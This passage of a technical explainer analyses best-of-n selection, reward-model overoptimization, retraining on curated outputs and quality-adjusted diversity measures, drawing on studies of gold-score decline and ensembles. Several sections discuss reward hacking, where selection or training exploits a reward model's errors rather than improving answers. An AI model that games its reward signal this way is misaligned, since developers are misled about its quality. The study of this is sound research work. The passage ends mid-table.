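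Some of this drop would occur with any judge. Correlations shrink when the items being compared are close in quality, just as height predicts basketball success less well among professionals than among the public. Responses that divide raters tend to have middling average ratings, which lie close together. Those averages are also less certain because individual ratings vary more. The result therefore doesn't prove that reward models are especially bad at judging contested responses.

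If a pool contains ten answers that people would rate equally, selection with a reward model will normally keep favoring one kind of answer, which reduces diversity without benefiting the user. This is an inference from the ratings, since Jiang and colleagues did not use the reward models to select responses.

### Large pools from a narrow model

If the reference model is already narrow, a larger pool contains more copies and paraphrases but few new ideas. Take a model that compares time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, as Llama did with the assistant's opening. A pool of 16 contains about 14 rivers. What selection then does depends on the reward model:

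| Reward model | Rivers at n = 1 | Rivers at n = 16 | Rivers at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the comparison | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Ranks every river first | 87% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Ranks every river last | 87% | 11% | almost 0% |

Selection contributes nothing in the top row, but readers can see this only by comparing the result with n = 1. In the middle row, selection raises the figure from 87% to 100%, and no larger pool could add more than those 13 percentage points. That increase requires a shift of only 0.14 nats. Best-of-16 shifts the distribution by 1.8 nats, so nearly all of its effect must be on other features, such as the wording of the river metaphors.

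The bottom row shows that selection can also undo narrowing. A pool of 16 contains at least one metaphor without a river 89% of the time, and a reward model that scored fresh comparisons highest would select one. Whether the winners as a group became more varied would depend on which alternatives it selected. If it always scored the thief highest, selection from pools large enough to contain one would replace the river with another cliché.

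Changing the prompt may widen the pool with less compute than raising n. Schaeffer and colleagues asked their 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and in another version told them to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. The most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of responses that the labelling model could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers also did not test whether the metaphors were any good.

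### Losing rare solutions

In mathematics it is easier to tell whether lost variety was useful, because a program can check the answers. Researchers measure this with Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Best-of-n with a perfect checker succeeds whenever the pool contains a correct answer, so its accuracy equals Pass@n. Training that lowers Pass@256 therefore also lowers the accuracy of best-of-256 with a perfect checker.

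Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass through the data and no KL penalty. They then made 256 attempts at each problem in four test sets. All the training methods raised accuracy on a single attempt. On MATH-500, for example, it went from 64.5% to 75.5% with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. With 256 attempts, the trained model was worse:

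| Test set | Base model, Pass@256 | REINFORCE, Pass@256 | Chen and colleagues' method, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

(AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the drop there is a single problem.)

Training can stop helping after only a few attempts. On MATH-500, a model trained with GRPO, another common training method, beat the base model at up to four attempts but was behind from eight onward. On AIME, the base model took the lead between 8 and 16 attempts. A developer who plans to use a perfect checker with a large pool might therefore do better with the base model.

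Chen and colleagues blame training on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts is correct, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256}\approx 1-10^{-15}.$$

Further training on that problem cannot raise Pass@256, but it keeps shifting probability from the model's less likely solutions to its most likely ones. Averaged over OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, single-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

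Despite the overall fall, some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Their method, shown in the last column of the table, gives most weight to problems that the model rarely solves. A model trained with it solved three more AIME problems than the base model in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make a model lose its rare solutions, at least with 7 billion parameters and one training set.

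The reward came from a program that compared answers with the correct ones, so bias in a reward model cannot explain these losses. Using the same program to select from the base model's samples would not have caused them, because best-of-256 would still have solved 78.5% of the OlympiadBench problems.

Training can also spread narrowing from one prompt to another. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the different final answers that a Llama and a Qwen model produced during training, and compared each count with that from the same number of samples from the untrained model. Training produced fewer different answers overall, including on questions that the model had not yet solved. This is surprising because the part of the training signal that rewards correct answers is zero when every attempt at a question fails. Song and colleagues infer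 that the model became more predictable on the questions it had solved and that this predictability spread to the unsolved ones. The set of unsolved questions may differ between both models, which makes the comparison a little uneven.

Unlike training, best-of-n selection on one prompt does not change the pool of samples for any other prompt. The same template can still win on many prompts, but only if a response that uses it gets the highest reward model score in each of those pools.

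### Selecting, retraining and selecting again

The contrast between selection and training disappears if developers train the next model on the winners. If each new model reproduces the previous winners exactly, every further round multiplies the effective pool size by n. Five rounds of best-of-16 match best-of-1,048,576 and move the distribution 12.9 nats. Each winner still comes from a pool of only 16, so the compute needed for sampling no longer keeps the effective pool small.

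Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a milder version of this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures per request. Users enlarge the one they like, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. Developers can then train on this dataset, so users' choices can affect the next model even if nobody intended to select training data.

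In their model, the person or reward model choosing among n candidates doesn't always take the best. The probability of choosing candidate k is

$$\frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{r(y_j)}},$$

where r is the score. Take four answers with scores of 0.4, 1.3, −0.2 and 0.9, like the sleep advice in the first example. Best-of-4 always returns the answer that scored 1.3, whereas this rule chooses it 43% of the time. If the next model learns the distribution of the picks exactly, it becomes

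$$p_{t+1}(y)=p_t(y)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{n\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}e^{r(y_i)}}\right],$$

with the average taken over the other n − 1 candidates, drawn from the current model. As in best-of-n, the weight on any response is always below n.

As n grows, the weight approaches e^r divided by the average of e^r, whereas best-of-n selection keeps getting stricter. After t rounds with very large pools, a response's original probability has been multiplied by e^(tr), up to a constant factor, which gives the RLHF target with β = 1/t. Each further round of picking and retraining therefore has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, even though nobody computes a penalty or trains directly on the scores.

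Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the process continues on picks alone, the model converges to

$$p_*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,\mathbf{1}[r(y)=r_*]}{P_0(r=r_*)},$$

where p₀ is the original model and r₊ₘₐₓ is written here as r_*, the highest score it can produce. In words, the final model writes only top-scoring responses, in the same proportions relative to one another as the original model did. The proof assumes that scores have an upper limit and that the original model has a positive probability of reaching it. It also assumes that every new model can represent any distribution and learns it without error.

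How much variety survives depends on how many responses share the top score. Pass-or-fail marking should preserve the variety among passing solutions, as it does in a single round of best-of-n. Chen and colleagues, however, argue that training on a pass-or-fail reward narrows the set of correct solutions in practice. The difference is plausible because the theorem assumes perfect learning from unlimited data, whereas a model that learns from a few attempts reinforces the correct solutions it happens to sample.

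If a reward model gives every response a different score, the theorem predicts total collapse to the single top-scoring response. This would take a long time because, with four candidates, a response's probability must grow less than fourfold per round. A particular 200-token answer with a log-probability of −200 would need at least 145 rounds to become the usual response. Templates would spread much sooner, since a feature found in 1% of responses could in principle dominate after four or five rounds.

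Ferbach and colleagues tested the process on simple artificial data and on small pictures of ten kinds of object. When they scored pictures by an image classifier's confidence that they showed an airplane, the model produced almost only airplanes after ten rounds of retraining. When they instead used the classifier's confidence in the class it rated most likely, the shares of the ten classes became more unequal, even though this score didn't explicitly favor any class. This was presumably because the classifier recognizes some objects more confidently than others. A reward model with no explicit preference for a layout or an opinion could have a similar effect if it scored some kinds of response more confidently.

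For text, the nearest comparison is the repeated DPO experiment by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, which made bold text much more common than a single round did. The experiment trained on losing responses as well as winning ones and counted particular features, so it shows that repeated retraining can make templates increasingly common, but not how much overall diversity remains.

### Fresh data and differing preferences

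Collapse can be avoided if some of the training data comes from elsewhere. Let s be the share of picks in each round's training data and 1 − s the share of fresh examples, which may be real data or samples from the original model. Every new model is a mixture that contains the reference distribution with weight 1 − s, so each kind of response keeps at least that fraction of its reference share. If half the data is fresh and 20% of the fresh examples are numbered lists, at least 10% of responses will be numbered lists after any number of rounds, however low the reward model scores them.

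Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on the total distance. As long as fewer than one training example in n is a pick, the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds

$$-\log\!\left(1-\frac{s\,(n-1)}{1-s}\right).$$

With four candidates and picks making up 20% of the training data, the limit is 1.4 nats. With 1,000 candidates, the guarantee holds only if picks make up less than 0.1% of the data. A larger share may still be safe in practice. In the experiment with classifier confidence, picks made up a third of the data, and the ten classes kept roughly equal shares while the average score rose and then leveled off.

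Differences in what people want don't necessarily preserve variety. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the model to raters with different preferences. Without fresh data, the process still converges, to the responses with the highest utility averaged over raters. It is also unstable, in that a small change in the scores can lead to a very different final model. For instance, if two responses are almost tied, such a change could decide which of them takes over. With fresh data, and again with fewer than one pick in n, the process has a single end point that changes only gradually with the scores.

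This extension makes collapse more likely because Zhao and colleagues draw the variation in taste independently for each candidate, as though a different person had rated each one. In practice, the same person usually looks at the whole pool. Suppose half the users always pick a response that supports a new housing development when the pool contains one, and the other half always pick one that opposes it. As long as most pools contain both, about half the picks in each round will support the development and half will oppose it. Either view would recover if it became rare, because its supporters would still choose it whenever it appeared.

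A single reward model removes this protection because it ranks every user's pool in the same way. It could preserve the split only by favoring responses that agree with each user.

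## Scoring the winners again: exploitation or improvement

Because a single reward model ranks every pool, it can select answers with the same features across many prompts. Its scores for the winners rise with n whether or not the answers improve, so researchers check for improvement by scoring the winners again with a second judge that was not used in the selection.

### How the test works

The researcher samples a large pool for each prompt, scores every response with both the proxy and the gold judge, and calculates the average gold score of the winners at each n. One pool is enough for every n up to its own size. If we rank the N responses in a pool from lowest to highest proxy score, the response in position k wins a random subset of n with probability

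$$\frac{\binom{k-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}},$$

because the other n − 1 members of the subset must all come from the k − 1 responses below it. Among the four answers about sleep in the first example, the numbered list has the highest proxy score and wins half of all possible pairs. The paragraph on coffee wins a third, the paragraph on bedtime a sixth, and the question none. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the gold reward at n = 2.

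Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind, as did *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The same weights would also give the share of winners at every n that use a template, such as a list or an opening compliment, so anyone who has run the gold-reward test could measure this without generating more text.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

The test in this form goes back to Gao and colleagues, who sampled from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. Under best-of-n selection, the average gold score (set to zero at n = 1) followed the curve

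$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the strength of the effect that eventually reverses it. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The formula correctly predicted the gold scores in a later test at n = 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak were at n = 32 (2.5 nats), the winners would be no better than ordinary samples by about n = 60,000 (10 nats). Past the peak, larger pools reduce both the variety and the quality of the output.

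The decline was smaller with larger proxies and more training data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The gold score rose and fell at much larger KL divergences under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues instead compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were much closer, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. A model trained to a KL divergence of 10 nats has therefore not necessarily exploited the reward model as much as best-of-60,000 has.

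Random error in the reward model cannot easily explain a falling gold score. For the toy case of independent noise described earlier, Gao and colleagues show that if the gold score and the noise both follow normal distributions, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold score. If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold score, the winners gain three quarters of a point per proxy point at every n. The gold score lags behind but never falls.

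Most of the fall has been attributed to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length after extra length stopped improving answers. Because this error favors a shared feature, it could make the winning responses more similar as well as worse.

### When a larger pool stops helping

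How much selection can improve responses depends on how much the reward model has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The study found the n that gave the highest gold score for each proxy. This peak score grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of training comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well.

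The paper also proves a limit for a simplified case. If K is the KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of gold scores and p the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in gold score is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With 10,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the limit stops rising at n of about 550, where it is 3.3 standard deviations. Larger pools narrow the output further without raising the guarantee. The proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent, so a comparison provides no information about responses outside it. Real reward models generalize from similar text, so the figure of 550 is only illustrative.

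Other theoretical analyses appear to disagree about whether best-of-n is optimal. According to Sriraman and Block, a 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues found it suboptimal when the goal is a high average true reward and the reward model has a small average squared error. Sriraman and Block instead measure success by win rate and assume that the reward model ranks most pairs of ordinary responses correctly. Under these conditions, best-of-n is optimal if the developer chooses n well. In both analyses, too large an n allows exploitation.

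Best-of-n selection can exploit a reward model's errors even when the model ranks almost all ordinary pairs correctly. Suppose one response in 1,000 is terrible, and the reward model scores terrible responses above all others but makes no other mistakes. It ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, yet best-of-1,000 returns a terrible response 63% of the time.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which true reward declines. They describe the rise and fall of true reward as inevitable in their abstract, but their theorem allows four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

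The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it seems to need a further condition, because the average true reward can change direction more than once as n grows. Suppose responses in the bottom half of the proxy ranking are bad, the next 49% are good, the next 0.999% are bad and the top 0.001% are good. The share of good winners is 49% at n = 1, 85% at n = 16, 1% at n = 1,000 and almost 100% at n = 1,000,000. There is a single peak if quality rises and then falls only once along the proxy ranking. Unless developers know that this condition holds, they cannot be sure that a gold score that declines between n = 64 and n = 256 will keep declining.

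### Reward models that differ only by chance

Gao and colleagues' gold judge was itself a reward model. Another way to test for exploitation is to train several reward models on the same preferences and check whether they choose the same winners. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

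The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest, at 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of the same 16 responses, they picked the same one only 39% to 45% of the time, across all sizes and both tasks with human preferences (summaries and helpful dialogue). Models from the same pretraining run agreed 55% to 70% of the time. With 64 summaries to choose from, models from different pretraining runs agreed only 26% to 30% of the time.

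Choosing a different winner isn't necessarily a sign of exploitation. The best few of 64 summaries may be almost equally good, and a tiny difference in scoring is then enough to change the choice. The scores that the other models gave to each winner are more informative. For summaries and the largest reward models, they were:

| n | Score from the selecting model | From models with the same pretraining | From models with different pretraining | Share of the gain that different pretraining confirmed |
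|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 76% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 76% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 76% |

Eisenstein and colleagues stress the gap between the selecting model's scores and the others', which widens from 0.15 points at n = 2 to 0.53 at n = 64. But the gap stays at about a quarter of the gain (the last column is calculated from their scores), a pattern that independent noise would produce. That quarter came from quirks of the selecting model. For the dialogue task, the confirmed share of the gain fell only from 82% at n = 2 to 81% at n = 32.

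A reward model's quirk can still make winners alike, because the model applies it to every prompt. If one model overrates rhetorical questions, they will become more common among the winners it picks but not among those the other four pick. Choosing one of the five models at random for each request would probably restore some variety, although each answer would still reflect the quirks of the model that picked it.

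The confirmed 76% is harder to interpret, because a gain that appears in every reward model's scores could still be exploitation. The models were trained on the same preference data, so they may share the same errors.

### What ensembles correct and what they leave

If reward models have different quirks, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues selected responses by the average score of an ensemble of five reward models. They then used a larger T5 model to judge the winners against ordinary samples from the fine-tuned language model.

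| Selector (3 billion parameters per model) | Win rate, summaries, n = 64 | Win rate, dialogue, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble with one shared pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble with five pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, was not, and it also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single reward models. Its ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of ensemble on dialogue.

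An ensemble changes which features selection favors but does not reduce the total amount of narrowing, because its average score is still a fixed ranking.

Training against the reward models optimized their scores more strongly than selection did and caused visible declines in the larger T5 judge's scores. On the dialogue task, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the judge's average score from 1.43 to −0.35 when training used single reward models of the smallest size. When training used the averaged scores of reward models from five pretraining runs, the same change lowered it only from 1.51 to 1.22.

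Some templates spread even with the ensemble:

- In dialogue, lists appeared in about 50% of answers after RLHF, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. This happened with the ensemble and with three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. Summaries grew much longer under the individual members too.
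- In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. All the members had this effect.

The list result is odd because the preference data contained no obvious preference for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can make the same wrong extrapolation when responses move far from the training data, so that agreement between the models gives false reassurance. But the researchers identified the patterns by hand and did not test whether people disliked the lists, some of which readers may well have found useful.

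They counted these features only after RLHF. Best-of-n could in principle have had the same effect with a small pool. If 8% of ordinary answers contained lists and the reward model ranked those answers above all others, about half the winners would contain a list at n = 9 and 93% at n = 32. The figures would be lower if the reward model only gave lists a bonus.

### Changing the selection rule

If a template wins through exploitation, a selection rule that relies less on the reward model's errors should make the template rarer and raise the gold score. Researchers developed several such rules to improve quality, but they can also serve as experiments on why outputs converge. The table applies three of them to the four answers about sleep, with invented distances and errors:

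| Answer | Score | Mean distance from the pool | Score minus 3 × distance | Chance under soft selection (λ = 4) | Prediction error | Score minus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bedtime | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B: numbered list | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 81% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C: question | −0.2 | 0.6 | −2.0 | 0.2% | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| D: coffee | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Ordinary best-of-4 returns B. Subtracting either distance or prediction error changes the winner to D, while soft selection still usually returns B.

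**Regularized best-of-n** penalizes candidates for being unusual. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) tested two versions in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment*. One subtracts a constant β times the candidate's average embedding distance to the pool from its score, as in the table. The other adds β times the candidate's log-probability under the reference model.

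They drew 128 responses to each of 805 instructions, then used one reward model to select a winner and others to judge it. The distance version beat ordinary best-of-n in every combination of selector and judge except SHP-Large with SHP-XL, two reward models trained on the same dataset. The scores of those two models had a rank correlation of 0.66. SHP-Large's correlation with the other two judges was only 0.29 and 0.20, and with those judges a strong penalty worked best. The log-probability version could also beat ordinary selection when the selector and judge correlated weakly, but it was sensitive to β.

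Jinnai and colleagues conclude that exploitation isn't a problem when the two models are closely correlated. Another possible explanation is that SHP-XL learned the same mistakes as SHP-Large from their shared dataset, so its scores would not reveal them. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble results make this a serious possibility.

Neither penalty preserves variety. With a very large β, the distance version returns the most central response in the pool, and the log-probability version returns the most probable one. Either penalty might make an opening compliment found in 1% of responses rarer, because it makes a response unusual, and a numbered layout found in 60% more common, because it makes a response typical. If the gold score rises under such a penalty, the reward model was probably overrating unusual responses, which is evidence that its errors didn't mainly favor common templates.

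**Soft best-of-n** multiplies every score by a constant λ, then picks one of the n samples at random using the same rule as Ferbach and colleagues' model of users' choices. A λ of zero gives an ordinary sample, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.

In the earlier example, a template appeared in 10% of responses, and a bonus of one standard deviation raised its share of best-of-1,000 winners to about 71%. With a pool that large, soft selection at λ = 1 comes close to the RLHF target and multiplies the template's odds by e, so it appears in only about 23% of outputs. But the average proxy score rises by only about one standard deviation, compared with more than three under ordinary selection.

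Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning λ avoids the loss of true reward at large n, but the evidence from robot control is less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* compared four values of λ with ordinary selection at n = 75, running 60 cases ten times each. No value was best for both safe task completion and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

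**Pessimistic scoring** lowers the score of any response on which the reward model is likely to be unreliable. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* trains an error model on typical responses. If the error model predicts badly on a new response, the response is probably atypical, so the method subtracts the prediction error from its score. The paper reports that this substantially reduces the decline in quality at large n. It also proves an advantage over best-of-n, but in a simplified linear setting that is not meant to model language realistically. Like the distance penalty, this method would not penalize a template that is already typical.

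Sriraman and Block propose a penalty whose effect on variety is clearer. It uses a divergence that equals zero as long as no response becomes more than M times as likely as before. If we treat this as a strict limit, the ideal selector chooses at random from the top 1/M of responses. With M = 16, that is the top 6.25%, and the distribution moves 2.8 nats however large the pool is. A compliment found in 1% of responses could appear in at most 16% of outputs, even if the reward model ranked every response containing it above all the others. Sriraman and Block also prove that performance under their penalty does not decay as n grows.

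### Reading the result of a remedy

A remedy that only selects less strictly will make most templates rarer and may also raise the gold score, so the comparison should include ordinary best-of-n with a smaller pool. This baseline is hard to beat, since Sriraman and Block report that well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed Huang and colleagues' more complicated remedy in practice, in either quality or the number of samples needed.

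| Template share, against ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n | Gold score | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | The reward model overrated the template |
| Lower | Lower | The template may have been useful, or the remedy also discarded other good features |
| Unchanged | Higher | The remedy corrected a different error |

A short literature search found gold-reward results for these remedies, but no study that also counted how often a template appeared among the winners or measured their diversity. The formatting-neutral reward model of Zhang, Xiong and colleagues would suit such a test, but they did not use it to select responses.

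Tuning is also a practical obstacle, because each remedy has at least one setting to choose, and choosing it well requires gold scores. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which proposes a related method for combining models, notes that developers can usually obtain gold scores for only a small calibration sample. A setting that works on a few hundred prompts may fail on unusual ones.

### Falling quality without convergence, and the reverse

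A falling gold score shows overoptimization, but the convergence of outputs may not have caused the fall. If a reward model overrates confident false claims, the gold score will fall as the pool grows, because larger pools contain more of these claims. The claims may still differ in every response.

To connect the fall to a template, a researcher can compare responses from the same pool that have equal proxy scores. If lists with a proxy score of 3 have an average gold score of 1.2 and paragraphs with that proxy score average 2.0, the reward model overrates lists relative to paragraphs, and selection will favor them more than their quality justifies. If the average gold scores are equal, selection favors lists no more than their quality justifies, as measured by the gold judge. The responses might still differ in other ways, such as length, so the comparison is stronger if the researcher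 rewrites the lists as paragraphs and has the judge score both versions.

That assumes the judge doesn't share the same bias. GPT-4 Turbo, a common choice, preferred the version with a list in about three quarters of paired format tests. Using it as the gold judge would make some exploitation of lists look like improvement.

Outputs can also converge while the gold score is high. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes as the preference labels. They used its judgments to train smaller reward models, then trained story-writing models against those with repeated rounds of DPO on fresh samples. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line.

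In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, neither the reward model nor the gold judge could penalize repetition across prompts. The experiments did not include best-of-n, but a gold judge that scores selected responses separately has the same limitation. A rising gold score therefore does not show that losing variety across prompts is harmless.

Raychev and colleagues also tried a second judge. They had compared reward models that give a verdict directly with ones that write out their reasoning first, and the gold judge usually preferred stories from the first kind of training. In the two settings they checked again, its ratings implied win rates of about 68% and 82% on the usual Elo scale. A larger model from the same Qwen3 family preferred those stories in only 17 of 40 comparisons in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other, or 42 of 80 overall, which is close to chance. Much of the apparent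 advantage may therefore have reflected what the reward models had in common with the gold judge, whose labels they were trained on.

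## Diversity among answers that are good enough

A second judge can check whether the winners are better on average, but not whether the variety lost to selection was worth keeping. Much of the variety in raw samples is worthless. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) shows five responses from a base model to one question, one of which is a block of JSON, a data format meant for software. Any sensible selector would discard it, and the remaining four would look more alike as a set. Because there are far more ways to answer badly than well, digressions, errors and garbled sentences also inflate diversity scores.

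Ordinary diversity measures don't separate variety among bad answers from variety among good ones. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that measures based on wording often failed to pick out real diversity in low-quality text, while measures based on content remained reliable. Even content measures can mislead when most outputs are broken. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared programs written by three Llama 3.1 models. The base model had the highest embedding diversity, but very few of its programs ran.

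### Counting only the programs that run

Shypula and colleagues propose counting different meanings only among outputs that pass a quality threshold:

$$\text{effective semantic diversity}=\frac{\text{number of different meanings among valid outputs}}{\text{number of outputs}}.$$

They first applied it to code, where no judge is needed. They took 108 competition problems and removed each one's goal, leaving a description of the input, an example and a function name. The models could write any function that accepted the input. A program was valid if it ran without errors and produced output on every test case, and two programs had the same meaning if their outputs matched on every test case. If 20 of 32 programs are valid and produce eight different sets of outputs, the score is 8/32, or 25%.

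The models came from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7, 8 or 70 billion parameters. Some were base models, and others had been trained further with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 32 programs per task under three prompt formats. The table shows the differences between the reinforcement-learning and SFT models in standard deviations. A plus sign means the reinforcement-learning models scored higher.

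| Measure on code | Difference from SFT |
|---|---|
| Share of programs that are valid | +3.2 |
| Runs of words (EAD) | −1.2 |
| Syntax | −2.4 |
| Embeddings | −2.3 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +2.5 |
| Different meanings, valid programs only | −3.1 |

The last two rows are compatible because the reinforcement-learning models produced many more working programs. Those programs duplicated one another more often, but the total number of different working programs still went up. DPO's advantage over SFT on this total was small and not statistically significant.

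The threshold here is objective but low. A program that prints N² and one that prints N² + 1 count as having two different meanings, even if neither is useful.

### Stories, where the scores disagree

For 100 story prompts, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, grade each story's quality and the similarity of pairs. Instead of a threshold, they multiplied one minus the similarity by the quality of both stories. Their summary reports a large advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT, at 2.8 standard deviations. The scores they list for each model tell a different story (averaged here over the three prompt formats, out of 100):

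| Llama 3.1 version | Quality, 8B | Raw diversity, 8B | Adjusted, 8B | Quality, 70B | Raw diversity, 70B | Adjusted, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9 | 50 | 66 | 15 |
| SFT | 57 | 59 | 19 | 62 | 55 | 19 |
| DPO | 88 | 32 | 19 | 90 | 27 | 19 |
| PPO | 89 | 28 | 19 | 91 | 26 | 18 |

Base models have the highest raw diversity, followed by SFT, DPO and PPO. After adjusting for quality, base models rank last and the other three are nearly equal. Reinforcement learning scored lower than SFT in five of the nine matched comparisons, which doesn't fit the large advantage reported for it in the summary. A smaller test on ten other creative-writing prompts also found no significant advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT under either of two scoring rules.

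The safer reading is that preference training roughly halved the raw diversity of stories and that higher grades made up for it. How much higher grades raise the score depends on the formula. This one multiplies by quality twice, so raising every story's grade from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the score by 2.25 even if the stories are just as similar as before.

### Several views in one answer

Answers can also become more alike because each one contains more. Lake and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended ones from sources such as Reddit, with five samples per question at a temperature of 0.5. From the base model to the chat model, the proportion of distinct word stems that two answers share rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the disputed questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the others. GPT-4 also rated the chat model's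 answers more helpful, at 4.8 out of 5 compared with 2.2 on the disputed questions, and they were eleven times as long.

Longer answers on the same topic will share more words, so length could explain part of the rise in similarity. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and had an even higher similarity, 0.45.

To find out whether the chat model had lost anything useful, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of each base answer the chat answer covered. Base answers with a lot of uncovered material were mostly unhelpful. GPT-4 also sorted answers to the disputed questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides, consistently across samples. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different samples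 express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers the range of views.

The shift toward presenting both sides helps someone who reads a single answer, but it may not help someone who wants the best case for one side. Presenting both sides is also a stance, and it can become a template. It isn't always the better answer, since one of the disputed questions, about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, doesn't have two credible sides.

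Lake and colleagues found no sign that alignment systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but they warn against assuming this holds in high-stakes settings. They tested small models on two English datasets. They compared a base model with a finished chat model, so their results, unlike Kirk and colleagues', don't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training.

### How the verdict depends on the measure

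In a hypothetical example, 100 raw answers to the sleep question include 30 acceptable ones, which fall into 12 kinds (advice on light, on caffeine and so on). Another 100 answers, selected by repeated runs of best-of-n, include 95 acceptable ones, which fall into 8 kinds. The kinds are about equally common within each set.

| Measure | Raw | Selected |
|---|---|---|
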